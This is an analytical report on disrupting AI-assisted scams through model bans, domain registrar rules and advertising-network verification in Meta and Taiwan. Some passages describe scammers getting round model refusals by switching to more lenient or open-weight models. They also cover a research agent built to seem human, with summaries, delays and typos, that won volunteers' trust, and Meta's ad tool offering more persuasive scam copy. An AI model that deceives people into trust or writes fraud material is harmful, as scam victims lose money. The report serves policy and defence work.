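A scammer needs only one lenient model that writes well enough. GPT-5 and Claude were the least compliant models in Heiding and Lermen's phishing test, but a scammer they refused could turn to the other four. Heiding and Lermen point out that a scammer can try several models on a small group of targets and use whichever works best. Many scammers already combine models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning groups that used more than one.

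Switching to another company's AI model has drawbacks for scammers. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers had strict orders to keep workers off Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Workers used ChatGPT instead, and 30 of the 34 people interviewed about AI said they reached it through a *virtual private network (VPN)*, which hides a user's location. That so many kept using ChatGPT suggests that bans had been too rare or too easily reversed to drive them away, and that they would lose something by switching, if only convenience.

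Scammers can buy a criminal service that deals with AI companies for them. One such service, Xanthorox, ran on commercial and open-source tools, according to the news site Security Affairs' summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its sellers advertised it as a private, custom-built AI for phishing and malware.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, describes a similar service called EvilTokens, which costs $1,500 plus $500 a month. It analyzes hacked company mailboxes and produces three tailored plans for business email compromise from each. It used Meta's open-weight Llama models to estimate how much money scammers could steal, and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model to translate emails. It ran Llama on servers belonging to Groq, a hosting company unrelated to xAI's Grok.

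A service of this kind is a better target for AI companies than a single scammer, because one ban can interrupt many customers at once. But the seller also has more reason to keep a replacement ready. If OpenAI cut off EvilTokens, the service would lose its translator, but it could use Llama instead. If Groq then cut off its access to Llama, the seller could run the model on rented computers.

Every model-layer defense is limited because no company can ban someone from a model they have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how good those models are. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight models are Chinese and have usually trailed the leading closed models by about six months to a year, though the most recent ones were already competitive on some tasks.

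By that estimate, the open-weight models of July 2026 were about as capable as the best closed models from the second half of 2025. The agent that passed for human in Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial ran on models released by February 2025. Test scores are an imperfect measure of how well a model can win someone's trust, but a scammer could probably now run the same kind of conversation without a closed model. The DeepSeek and GLM models in Squire's marketplace test, both from families with downloadable versions, almost never refused to play the seller.

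Rescorla concludes that nobody can practically prevent skilled users from misusing AI, and that policy should focus on what they do with the results. The argument is weaker for unskilled users. Running the most capable models takes specialized hardware, and a worker who copies and pastes between WhatsApp and ChatGPT may not know how to set one up. But a large syndicate can set one up for all its workers, and Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates already employ AI specialists.

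### Going back to human labor

A gang could also replace the model with people. Claude sent almost 170,000 messages a day for the dating-app studio, so if one person could write 1,000 a day, the studio would have needed about 170 full-time writers.

The scam compounds already have those writers. Insiders said that trafficked labor cost less than API access. Many workers cannot leave, and managers keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities. One worker told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Some of the network's chats mentioned escape attempts.

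The cost comparison may be out of date, because the interviews took place in late 2024 and 2025, and API prices were falling. By April 2026 the dating-app studio, which paid its gig workers, was running about three AI characters for every human. A compound that pays its workers little or nothing has less reason to switch to AI, though it also needs buildings, guards and protection from local officials. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to make automation more attractive, because software can run from anywhere.

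If a ban led a gang to traffic more people to answer messages in place of the AI, it would shift some of the harm from scam victims to those workers, which Guerette would call malign displacement. None of the companies' reports describes this happening. Cheap models could also have the opposite effect, reducing the demand for forced labor while increasing the number of scams.

### How much AI adds to a scam's success

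A fluent writer may lose very little by writing a single phishing email without AI, since ChatGPT's emails could match human ones in Heiding's earlier study of students. Heiding and Lermen see more danger in quantity. A model can write thousands of versions of one email, which makes it harder for filters to recognize known wording, and it can write them in languages the scammer doesn't speak. Heiding and Lermen's trial with older volunteers measured neither advantage.

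AI may add much more in long conversations. Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers, used four in a pilot and lost another ten before the trial ended. The remaining 22 texted both a human and an AI agent, each for at least 15 minutes a day. On the final questionnaires, they trusted the agent more overall. If people trusted both equally, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and sense of connection. The agent's leads in perceived reliability and on a scale of online trust were small enough to be due to chance.

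The result on obedience is more dramatic than the result on trust, but less firm. In the obedience test, 46% of volunteers installed the agent's app and 18% installed the human's, or about ten people against four. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so only those who installed just one of the two apps help show a difference. In an exact test for paired answers, a gap of six people passes the usual 5% significance threshold only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the agent's.

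Taken at face value, the trial's results mean that a scammer who replaced the agent with a human would lose about 60% of the people who comply. The real loss is probably smaller, because Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would do better than the university staff in the trial. Volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, so it may also have done better partly because it was more attentive. A scam compound can match some of that attention by having workers spend more time on each victim, though it would then need more workers.

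The trial also did not cover the most valuable part of the scam, the final demand for money. It asked participants only to install a harmless app, which is a small request by comparison. In the compounds, senior staff take over once the victim trusts the worker, and insiders considered the final demand too important to hand to software.

### Which tasks need a leading model

A ban hinders scammers most when they need a model that few companies can supply, but most of the work in the documented cases didn't require one.

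| Task | What scammers or researchers used | Likely replacement after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and polishing messages | ChatGPT in scam compounds; GPT-4o-mini in EvilTokens | Almost any current model |
| Suggesting short replies | A small model in the dating apps | Another small model, or a script |
| Building fake websites | Gemini, according to Google's complaint | A strong open-weight model, or a ready-made template |
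| Holding conversations for days or weeks | Claude in the dating apps; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the trial | A strong open-weight model, or workers |
| Making live video calls | Gig workers in the dating apps; face-swapping in scam compounds | No change, because neither depends on a chatbot |

*The replacements are inferences from the cases and studies above.*

Ji and colleagues' test showed that a strong model helps with websites. But Outsider's kit came with 267 ready-made templates, so its customers needed AI only for designs the kit lacked.

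A chat model can sustain a long conversation with less ability than it seems to need, because the program around it can handle other tasks. In Gressel and colleagues' trial, that program supplied much of what made the agent seem human. Claude wrote the messages, while GPT-4o summarized each day's chat. The next morning, the program gave Claude those summaries and the last 20 messages, so that its replies could draw on what the volunteer had said earlier. The program also delayed replies, broke up long texts and added small typing errors. After a long silence, a model judged whether the volunteer would welcome another message. Because the program stores the memory and controls the timing, a scammer who loses access to one model can switch to another without starting the relationship again.

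The effect of a ban on scammers who use AI for live calls is harder to judge, because the trial allowed only text and the dating-app studio had people handle live calls. An automated caller has to understand speech, choose an answer and speak it in a convincing voice without an awkward pause. A scammer who needs such a system might therefore have fewer good substitutes after a ban than one who needs only text, but none of these cases tested that.

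## Domain registrars and registries: price, identity checks and takedowns

A scammer's website depends on a domain name and is not affected if the scammer loses a chatbot account. Researchers who study domain abuse count domain names and fake pages rather than money lost. Their figures are mostly for phishing and include scams made without AI.

### From purchase to suspension

A phisher who wants to imitate a bank opens an account with a registrar, picks an unregistered name that resembles the bank's, enters contact details and pays. The registrar passes the order to the registry, which adds the name to its *zone file*, the directory that lets browsers find every name under an ending such as .com. The phisher then connects the name to a server holding a fake login page and sends out the link.

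Phishers often use a domain name soon after buying it. *Phishing Landscape 2023*, by the domain-abuse consultancy Interisle, reports that 34% of phishing domains under generic endings such as .com were in use within 48 hours of first appearing. When security companies find a phishing page, they add its address to *blocklists*, which some browsers and email services use to block it. A registrar or registry can protect everyone, including people whose providers don't use the blocklist, by suspending the name. This removes the name from the zone file, so links to it stop working. The phisher can still attach the page to another name.

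Interisle judged that phishers had registered 65% of phishing domains themselves. The rest belonged to hacked websites or to services that host pages for many users. Suspending a hacked shop's domain would take the whole shop offline, so the company hosting the site has to remove the fake page instead.

Registrars and registries suspend a domain after the scam has started, too late to help people who have already typed in their passwords. They can also try to prevent the purchase by charging more, asking for identity papers, checking that a phone number works, or refusing names that contain a famous brand. The registries for .eu, .nl and .be use software to flag suspicious orders. Prevention can protect every potential victim, but the seller has to judge a buyer who has not yet done anything wrong.

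In practice, many registrars check very little. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, went through the steps of buying suspicious names, such as "facebook-login-page", from 31 registrars, stopping before payment. Only two blocked the brand names. Another registrar automatically recommended one of the names for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users". Most registrars sent a message to confirm the buyer's email address, but only six checked that the phone number worked.

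### What attracts phishers to a registrar

Nosyk and colleagues studied why phishers prefer some registrars and domain endings. They worked with ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which accredits registrars and oversees generic endings. Countries set their own rules for endings such as .de and .cn.

The team collected 534,000 phishing addresses reported between August 2023 and January 2024 and narrowed them to about 28,000 domains that phishers appeared to have registered themselves. It described registrars and domain endings by 73 features, including prices, payment methods, identity checks and the time taken to remove malicious domains. It had complete data for 14,474 of the domains. After merging similar features and dropping others, the team used 14 features in a *regression*, a statistical model that estimates how each feature relates to an outcome while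 holding the others constant. The outcome was the number of malicious domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending.

The model is multiplicative. If a feature has the coefficient *b*, each additional unit multiplies the expected number of malicious domains by *e*ᵇ. The coefficient for a dollar of discount was 0.40, and

*e*⁰·⁴⁰ ≈ 1.49

so each dollar of discount went with 49% more malicious domains. A two-dollar discount would go with about 2.2 times as many.

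A second model asked whether the same features separated malicious domains from a sample of legitimate ones.

| Feature | Number of malicious domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar of discount | +49% | +1.3% |
| Each dollar off the registration price itself | about +7% | no clear difference |
| API for opening accounts or registering domains | +401% | no clear difference |
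| Free web hosting | +88% | no clear difference |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% | −19% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% | no clear difference |
| Free security certificates | −81% | no clear difference |
| Slower removal of malicious domains | almost none | no clear difference |

*Results of the two models in INFERMAL.*

The 49% figure applies to promotional discounts, though it is often presented as the effect of any price cut, including in the study's own abstract. Phishers like cheap names, and nearly half of the malicious domains cost $2 or less. But price matters little to a buyer with a stolen credit card, and some of the domains were expensive, including one that imitated the US Postal Service and cost $69.

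These results are correlations. The first model did not adjust for how many domains each registrar sold in total, so a feature common among large registrars could appear to attract phishers when it attracts all customers. This may explain much of why registrars with an API had about five times as many malicious domains, since the second model showed no clear sign that their domains were more likely to be malicious. The result for free certificates probably reflects something else about the registrars that offer them, because phishers use certificates too and it is hard to see why a free one would drive them away.

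If one registrar ends its discounts, phishers may move to a competitor. Even a perfect model of which registrars phishers choose therefore could not predict how many would give up if every registrar became stricter.

The finding on removal speed is weaker than it looks. To make sure that domains were malicious, the team kept only those that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month, which left out the slowest cases. The regression also excluded Gname and NiceNIC, two registrars with many malicious domains, because the team's source of price data did not cover them. Among the remaining domains, the average time to removal was about an hour. A phisher may not care whether a page lasts one hour or three, as Nosyk and colleagues suggest, but could still care whether it lasts an hour or a month.

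### China's .cn rules and the move to .ru

Sudden rule changes give better evidence of cause, because researchers can compare the same market before and after. In 2007 and 2008, the Chinese registry sold .cn names for one yuan, then worth 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers began using them. On December 14, 2009, the registry began to require paper documents and limited purchases by individuals and through foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to about $10.

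In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues traced what the spammers did next by looking up when 1,000 domains advertised in spam had been registered. New .cn registrations by spammers almost stopped within days. By mid-January, spammers were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had once registered .cn names. They kept sending .cn links for six weeks, apparently from a stockpile, and then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change, so the near-complete drop in new .cn registrations produced almost no net reduction.

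The price and the paperwork requirements changed together, so it is unclear which drove the spammers out. Much of the fall also came just before the announcement, perhaps because some buyers had heard about the plan. But the spammers clearly wanted to avoid the changes, and they could because another cheap domain ending was available. Liu and colleagues concluded that a higher minimum price everywhere would deter spammers but make all other buyers pay more, while a rise in one place would do little.

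They also studied suspensions at eNom, a large registrar that agreed in September 2010 to act on reports of illegal online pharmacies from LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies. Of 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains at eNom, 67% were suspended, and owners moved another 12% to other registrars. The suspensions took away names that spammers had already paid for, which the .cn rules had not done. However, eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the researchers' sample, so the agreement did not cover most of the trade.

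### The end of Freenom's free domains

Freenom, a Dutch company, gave away domain names under five country endings, including .tk and .ml, and made money from advertisements on names that had expired. According to Interisle's 2022 report, these endings accounted for 14% of the world's phishing domains. Freenom stopped registering names in early 2023, after Meta sued it and a Dutch court appointed a director to its board in a dispute with an investor.

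Phishing under the five endings fell sharply. Netcraft's *Impact of Freenom halting registrations on cybercrime* (2023) reports that, by the security company's own count, it blocked phishing on 2,865 Freenom domains in January and 462 in June, a fall of 84%. Phishing also fell worldwide, from about 565,000 attacks between November and January to 382,000 between February and April. Interisle expected the dip to be temporary because phishing was too profitable for criminals to give up.

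Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* counted just under 1.9 million phishing attacks in the year to April 2024, nearly 50,000 more than the year before. The share of phishing domains with endings introduced since 2012, such as .top and .xyz, rose from 25% to 42%. Attacks through *subdomain providers* rose by 51%, or about 150,000, to more than 450,000. These companies let customers publish pages under an address the provider already owns, often for free, so a phisher does not have to buy a domain. Since total attacks rose by only about 50,000, attacks by other routes must have fallen by about 100,000.

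Even with this much displacement, closing Freenom may have slowed the growth of phishing. Phishing grew by 61% and then 65% in the two years before the closure, but by less than 3% in the year after. If it would otherwise have kept growing quickly, the loss of free domains may have prevented hundreds of thousands of attacks. Growth may also have slowed for unrelated reasons, and the cause cannot be determined from the totals.

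Strutt (2026) reports in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that the share of phishing domains with country-code endings fell sharply after Freenom's demise, while the share with generic endings grew, a shift that has lasted.

### ICANN's 2024 contract changes

As phishers moved to generic domain endings, more phishing came under ICANN's contracts with registries and registrars. Since April 2024, these contracts have required both to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or one of three related abuses.

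According to the DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* (2025), registrars and registries dealt with 13% of phishing and malware domains within 24 hours in September 2024 and 20% in early 2025. The share they dealt with within a week reached 55%. The new rules may have caused some of the improvement, but the first measurement came five months after the rules took effect, and there was no comparison group.

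Even at the later rate, four out of five malicious domains were still working after a day. Suspension was far slower than the one-hour average in INFERMAL, mainly because Nosyk and colleagues left out of that average any domains that nobody suspended within a month. A suspension the following week makes almost no difference to a phisher who sends all his messages on one morning. It matters more to a gang running a fake investment exchange, which needs its website for as long as the victim keeps paying.

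### Malicious registrations in 2025

Criminals still have little trouble buying domains. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, checked the 85 million generic domains registered in 2025 against blocklists and found that 8.5 million of them, or 10%, were listed by mid-May 2026.

Rose and Aaron think the true share could be 20%. They expect late additions to bring the total to 10.1 million. They then add two-thirds, because ICANN's researchers had found about two unlisted domains for every three listed ones when they examined names registered in the same batches:

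10.1 million × 5/3 ≈ 16.8 million

The 10% is a count of listings, while the 20% is a projection that depends on the ICANN ratio holding across the market.

Five registrars (Dynadot, Gname, Namecheap, NameSilo and GoDaddy) sold half of the blocklisted domains. Much of this concentration reflects their size, since they also sold about 39% of all new generic domains. GoDaddy is among the five even though blocklists included only 4.7% of its new domains, compared with 40% of Gname's.

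The worst rates were at eight smaller registrars, where more than half of new domains were blocklisted. NiceNIC had the highest rate, at 88%. Together the eight sold about 2% of new generic domains and 14% of the blocklisted ones. Closing them all would inconvenience few honest buyers, but most malicious domains would still be sold, even if none of the eight's criminal customers switched to another registrar.

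Criminals mostly buy domains in bulk. Rose and Aaron estimate that 88% of the blocklisted domains were bought in runs of at least ten through one registrar, with no more than ten minutes between purchases. In the largest run, a single registrar sold 10,848 meaningless .bond names in just over five hours, or about one every two seconds. The registrar was offering .bond names for 75 cents at about that time.

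A registrar has some reason to tolerate such customers. They never renew, so each sale earns little, but they buy in large numbers and come back for more. Rose and Aaron also infer that most of them pay with real money, because registrars cancel far fewer new domains than they would if many were bought with stolen cards. Low prices do not always attract these customers. The .xyz ending added 7.2 million names in 2025, and only 3.8% of them were on blocklists. Rose and Aaron could not identify what its registry had done differently.

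### A supplier of domains for investment scams

One of the largest buyers was FUNNULL, a company that supplies web infrastructure to scammers in Southeast Asia. The FBI has connected it to most of the fake cryptocurrency investment sites reported to the bureau. American victims of those sites reported losing more than $200 million, or over $150,000 each on average.

FUNNULL bought long series of numbered names, such as those between 00001.loan and 99999.loan, and spread them over several registrars and domain endings. The .loan ending grew from 7,000 names in January 2024 to 132,258 in September 2025, and Rose and Aaron attribute at least 100,000 of them to FUNNULL. The US government sanctioned the company in May 2025, which barred Americans from doing business with it. FUNNULL then registered thousands more .loan names, including large sets at American registrars.

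Registrars and the registry removed only about 7% of the blocklisted .loan names in their first year. Rose and Aaron also found 31,774 unlisted .loan names that matched the same patterns, all still active. Blocklists would not have made up for the lack of takedowns, because they included only 57% of the 332,000 FUNNULL domains that the FBI published.

ICANN's definition of abuse may explain part of the inaction. Christian Dawson, who heads a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, points out in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* that blocklists include scam sites the definition does not cover. A fake exchange that persuades people to deposit money, without stealing a password or infecting a computer, may fall outside the contracts. If so, the contracts would exclude some of the costliest AI-assisted scams, and a registrar could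 leave those sites online without breaking ICANN's rules.

### Enforcement and the next set of rules

ICANN enforces its contracts mainly by following up on complaints. Between June 2025 and May 2026, it received 11,486 phishing complaints about registrars and sent 203 first notices asking a registrar for an explanation (ICANN, 2026). It issued formal breach notices only in July 2025. It did not suspend or terminate any registrar's accreditation over phishing, although most of the new domains at eight registrars were on blocklists.

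ICANN rejected most of the complaints, often because the domain was already suspended or the complainant had not told the registrar first. When ICANN did open a case, the registrar usually suspended the domain. The small number of notices therefore does not prove neglect, but the complaint process handles one report at a time, while the buyers get domains in batches of hundreds or thousands.

ICANN's *Final Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) identified a gap in registrars' contracts, which don't require a registrar that finds one phishing domain to check the other names on the same account. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policy for generic domain endings, proposed such a duty in its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (August 2026). Under the draft, a registrar with good evidence against one domain would have to look for others with the same account,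 naming pattern or servers, and investigate those too.

The duty could have exposed many of FUNNULL's .loan names, since Dynadot alone had sold more than 84,000 of the blocklisted and matching ones. It would not stop a buyer from starting again at another registrar, because each registrar would have to check only its own customers. The draft requires registrars to act "promptly" but sets no deadline, because most members of the working group thought any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others. ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* (2026) gives September 2027 as the planned date for the final report, and ICANN's board would then have to approve the policy.

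The GNSO also plans rules on API access for new customers, but as of August 2026 it had not yet convened the group that will write them. Prices are outside ICANN's policy remit, so ICANN cannot use its policies to limit discounts, the commercial feature most consistently linked to abuse in INFERMAL.

### Wrongful suspension and the burden on honest buyers

Suspending a domain takes down every website and mailbox that uses the name, and Dawson argues that much of the damage may be done before anyone can reverse the suspension. An email service can block a domain on moderate suspicion because it can correct a mistake quickly, but he thinks a registrar needs stronger evidence, including evidence that the owner is the culprit. The risk is greatest with subdomain providers, where suspending one domain to stop one phisher could disconnect thousands of innocent customers.

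Dawson represents companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules, and he does not document a wrongful suspension. Legitimate owners were harmed, however, when Gabon took back the .ga ending from Freenom in 2023. The new registry disabled more than 99.99% of the names and told owners to contact a registrar if they wanted theirs restored. Netcraft found that delays in the transfer also left some legitimate names open to hijacking. At least one owner had to register his domain again.

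Figures on mistaken suspensions are scarce. NiceNIC (2026) reported that it paused 8,160 domains in April 2026 and restored 350 of them, or 4.3%. A restoration does not prove that the pause was a mistake, since an owner may have cleaned up a hacked site or a criminal may have persuaded staff to restore the domain. NiceNIC also has an interest in appearing strict, given its 88% blocklisting rate. Even a 1% error rate would take 85,000 domains offline by mistake if registrars suspended all 8.5 million blocklisted domains.

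Checks on associated domains could spread a mistake from one name to many. Unrelated customers can appear connected because they use the same reseller or privacy service. The GNSO's draft calls for registrars to allow for this and exempts hacked domains, but it gives owners no way to appeal. ICANN's *2026-05-11 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG* (2026) records that members of the working group considered an appeals mechanism outside their remit and suggested it for future work. NCSG, which represents non-commercial users in ICANN's policy debates, wants a basic standard for appeals and public reporting of suspensions.

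Prevention imposes smaller costs on many more people. If every new generic domain had cost $5 more in 2025, honest buyers would have paid roughly $340 million to $380 million extra, assuming they bought as many names. The increase would hurt a phisher who buys thousands of names at 75 cents each, but it would barely affect a gang running a fake exchange, because $150,000 from one victim would cover the extra $5 on 30,000 domains. Higher prices would therefore deter mass phishing more than investment fraud.

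Identity checks take time and shut out some legitimate buyers, as China's limits on individuals did, while a criminal with forged papers may still get through. Registrars could instead judge customers by what they do. ICANN's issue report cites a proposal from the NetBeacon Institute, which works on domain abuse, to restrict accounts according to their age and whether anyone has reported them for abuse. A registrar could, for example, withhold its API from a new account until the customer had a clean record. Because criminals register most malicious domains in bulk, this would slow many of them down without affecting someone who wants a single name. It would also slow down honest businesses that need hundreds of names in their first week.

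## Advertising networks: verifying who pays for an advertisement

A fake trading site earns nothing until people visit it, and an advertising network can send it thousands of visitors. The network also takes the scammer's money, so it can ask who he is. Much of the public evidence on such checks comes from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described the documents in late 2025, in reports that The Pulitzer Prizes later republished. The figures in the documents cover scams made with and without AI, and many also include advertisements for other things Meta bans, such as illegal casinos.

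### From a new account to someone's feed

To advertise on Meta, a scammer needs an account. In 2025, opening one usually required only an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta often did not check, so banned advertisers could sign up again. The scammer then uploads the advertisement, chooses which countries and kinds of people to target, and sets a budget. Software reviews the advertisement, usually before it runs. Google's software considers the account's age, behavior and campaign patterns as well as the advertisement's content, according to the company's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*.

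Advertisers compete in an auction to reach each person. Meta also tries to match advertisements to people's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam advertisement is likely to see more of them.

An identity check can stop a scammer before the first auction, and automated review can stop a particular advertisement. If both fail, the network has to remove the advertisement after people have started to see it. Taiwan News reported that police in Taiwan called this an "endless loop" because they had to keep finding and reporting scams that Meta removed only when notified. The network's own rules also limit what it removes. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. Meta left up promotions for fake concert tickets and job offers from impostors.

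Horwitz tested the whole process in November 2025 by advertising an invented cryptocurrency business. The advertisements asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta began approving them within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil and drew over three dozen inquiries. Horwitz replied to these by explaining the test.

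Before the advertisements ran, Meta's AI tool offered ten versions that were more enticing. One promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz declined them, partly because Reuters does not allow its reporters to make false statements. A scammer could accept them, and so get persuasive copy from the advertising network after a chatbot had refused to write it.

### Banning at 95% certainty and charging suspects more

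Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when the estimate reached 95%. It let likely scammers below that level stay but charged them more to win auctions, which its staff called "penalty bids".

The threshold implies a judgment about two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraud, *H* the harm done by leaving a fraud in the auction, and *C* the cost of banning an honest business. Banning is the better choice on average when

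*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The right-hand side equals 0.95 when *C* is 19 times *H*, so a company that chose its threshold this way would regard banning one honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as letting one scammer continue at a higher price. Meta may not have reasoned this way. But if its estimates were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers it rated at 90% were frauds, and it let all 100 keep advertising.

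With penalty bids, Meta discounts a suspected scammer's bid when it compares bids for an advertising slot. Suppose an honest broker bids $10 for a set of views and a suspected scammer bids $12. If Meta counts only 70% of the suspect's bid, the $12 counts as $8.40 and the broker wins. The suspect would have to bid more than $14.29 to beat the broker. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, but he did not say how much reports fell.

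A higher price is most likely to drive out scams with thin margins, such as fake shops selling cheap goods. As with domain names, it would do little to stop investment fraud, where $20,000 from one victim pays for a lot of advertising. Penalty bids also give Meta a conflict of interest that a ban does not, because the scammers who stay pay Meta more for each advertisement.

Meta did not always ban advertisers that repeatedly broke its rules. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document, and some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

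### Resellers and forged documents

An identity check may reveal only whose account the scammer is using. China blocks Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it abroad, and Meta sells most of this advertising through 11 large agencies. These agencies share their accounts with smaller agencies, whose customers Meta may never deal with. Horwitz bought his test advertisements through such intermediaries. He told them he wanted to run banned advertisements, and they set up each account for $30 or less.

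The large agencies' accounts also had special protection. If Meta's software flagged one of their advertisements, the advertisement stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days. Meta staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach very large audiences.

Consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that advertisers used AI tools to make fake documents in case Meta asked for identification. A check that accepts an uploaded image will therefore stop fewer scammers than one that confirms the details with a government or company register. Ad networks may also need to check that an advertiser's address exists. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, although Meta found that more than half of its advertisements broke rules against deceptive practices. Reuters went to look for its listed headquarters and found the address did not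 exist. Meta said it had since cut ties with the company.

Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers also provide a rough test of enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Other changes in the market could have contributed, but the timing suggests Meta's own effort made a large difference. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

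Meta has since tightened a rule for companies that buy advertising for others. It told them not to combine several advertisers in one account unless they meet its conditions or have its written approval (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). Separate accounts make it easier to tell advertisers apart, but Meta still has to find out who each one is.

### Taiwan's duty to verify every advertiser

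Taiwan was one of the first places to require by law that advertising networks verify who pays for an advertisement, after a sharp rise in investment scam advertisements. Taipei Times (2023) reported that over about six weeks in April and May 2023, Taiwan's financial regulator found 1,615 likely scam advertisements on Meta and 105 on Google. Meta removed 83% of those on its platforms, and Google removed 24%.

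In 2023, Taiwan passed a law ordering social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for and got more time, but the government was still dissatisfied months later. In 2024, the government required platforms to verify all advertisers. Taiwan's current rules are in the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which took effect on July 31, 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA).

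Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

The fines Taiwan has imposed are much smaller. MODA told Reuters that it had fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. The largest known fine was NT$15 million, or about $513,000, for failing to disclose information about advertisers, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. According to TVBS News, another fine, of NT$2.5 million, followed reports of 1,686 advertisements without proper disclosure and 77 that Meta had removed late. At $180,000 each, fines for the 1,686 advertisements would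 have exceeded $300 million, though that rate may not have applied because a missing disclosure is a different offense from a missing identity check. The threat of larger fines seems to have influenced Meta's preparations more than any fine it paid.

### Why one measure fell by 29% and another by 96%

When Meta tested verification in the markets that required it, scam advertisements fell immediately, by as much as 29%. MODA told Reuters of far larger falls over the previous year, and its *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives newer figures.

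| Source | What it counted | Comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tests | Scam advertisements in markets requiring verification | Immediately after the change | Up to 29% |
| MODA, 2025 | Investment scam advertisements | Over about a year | 96% |
| MODA, 2025 | Advertisements impersonating someone | Over about a year | 94% |
| MODA, 2026 | High-risk financial and investment advertisements detected | 77,484 in the peak week of 2024; about 388 a week in June 2026 | 99% |
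| MODA, 2026 | Impersonation advertisements detected | 38,139 in the peak week of 2024; about 670 a week in June 2026 | 98% |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Meta's 29% is an estimate of the effect of verification alone. MODA's percentages include the effects of everything that changed in Taiwan. The ministry also scanned advertising platforms with its own AI system, set up a public reporting site, and shared information on new scams with the platforms. By mid-July 2026, the reporting site had received 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed fraud in about 542,000 of them.

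If verification cut investment scams by 29%, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the remaining 71% for the total to fall by 96%. By this calculation, verification contributed less to Taiwan's success than the other measures did. But the calculation may understate verification's effect. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned advertiser needs a new identity to return, and Meta's tests of the immediate effect would have missed much of that benefit.

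Another Meta analysis also suggests that verification could not have caused the whole fall. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If this compares totals, verified advertisers produced a third of it, so removing every unverified advertiser would have cut it by at most two-thirds. The figure covers more than scams, and some verified advertisers may have behaved better later because they could be identified.

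MODA's baseline exaggerates the fall somewhat because it is the worst week of 2024, and some decline from a record week is likely whatever a government does. But this could explain a drop from 77,484 to 388 only if ordinary weeks had extraordinarily low counts.

How MODA finds the advertisements could matter more. A scan counts only the scams it detects, so the total also falls if scammers learn to disguise their work or if a platform removes scams from the places where officials look. Meta did such a cleanup in Japan. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were using to find scams in the Ad Library, its public database of advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. After a few months they went four days without finding any, and a prominent Japanese legislator praised the decline.

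Meta later used the method in several other countries. Reuters does not name Taiwan among them, and there is no direct evidence that the method distorted MODA's figures. Stone said the searches were not misleading, because Meta removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect people from those advertisements, but they would also make a count based on the same searches fall faster than the number of scams people saw.

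The amount of money Taiwanese people lost to scams would be a better measure, but the evidence is mixed. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an article published by an American defense institute, reports that online scam losses fell 50% in the first 12 months of the government's wider anti-fraud program. That program also targeted suspicious bank accounts, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the advertising rules. TVBS News reported government data showing that losses surged between March and May 2025, after the number of cases had fallen.

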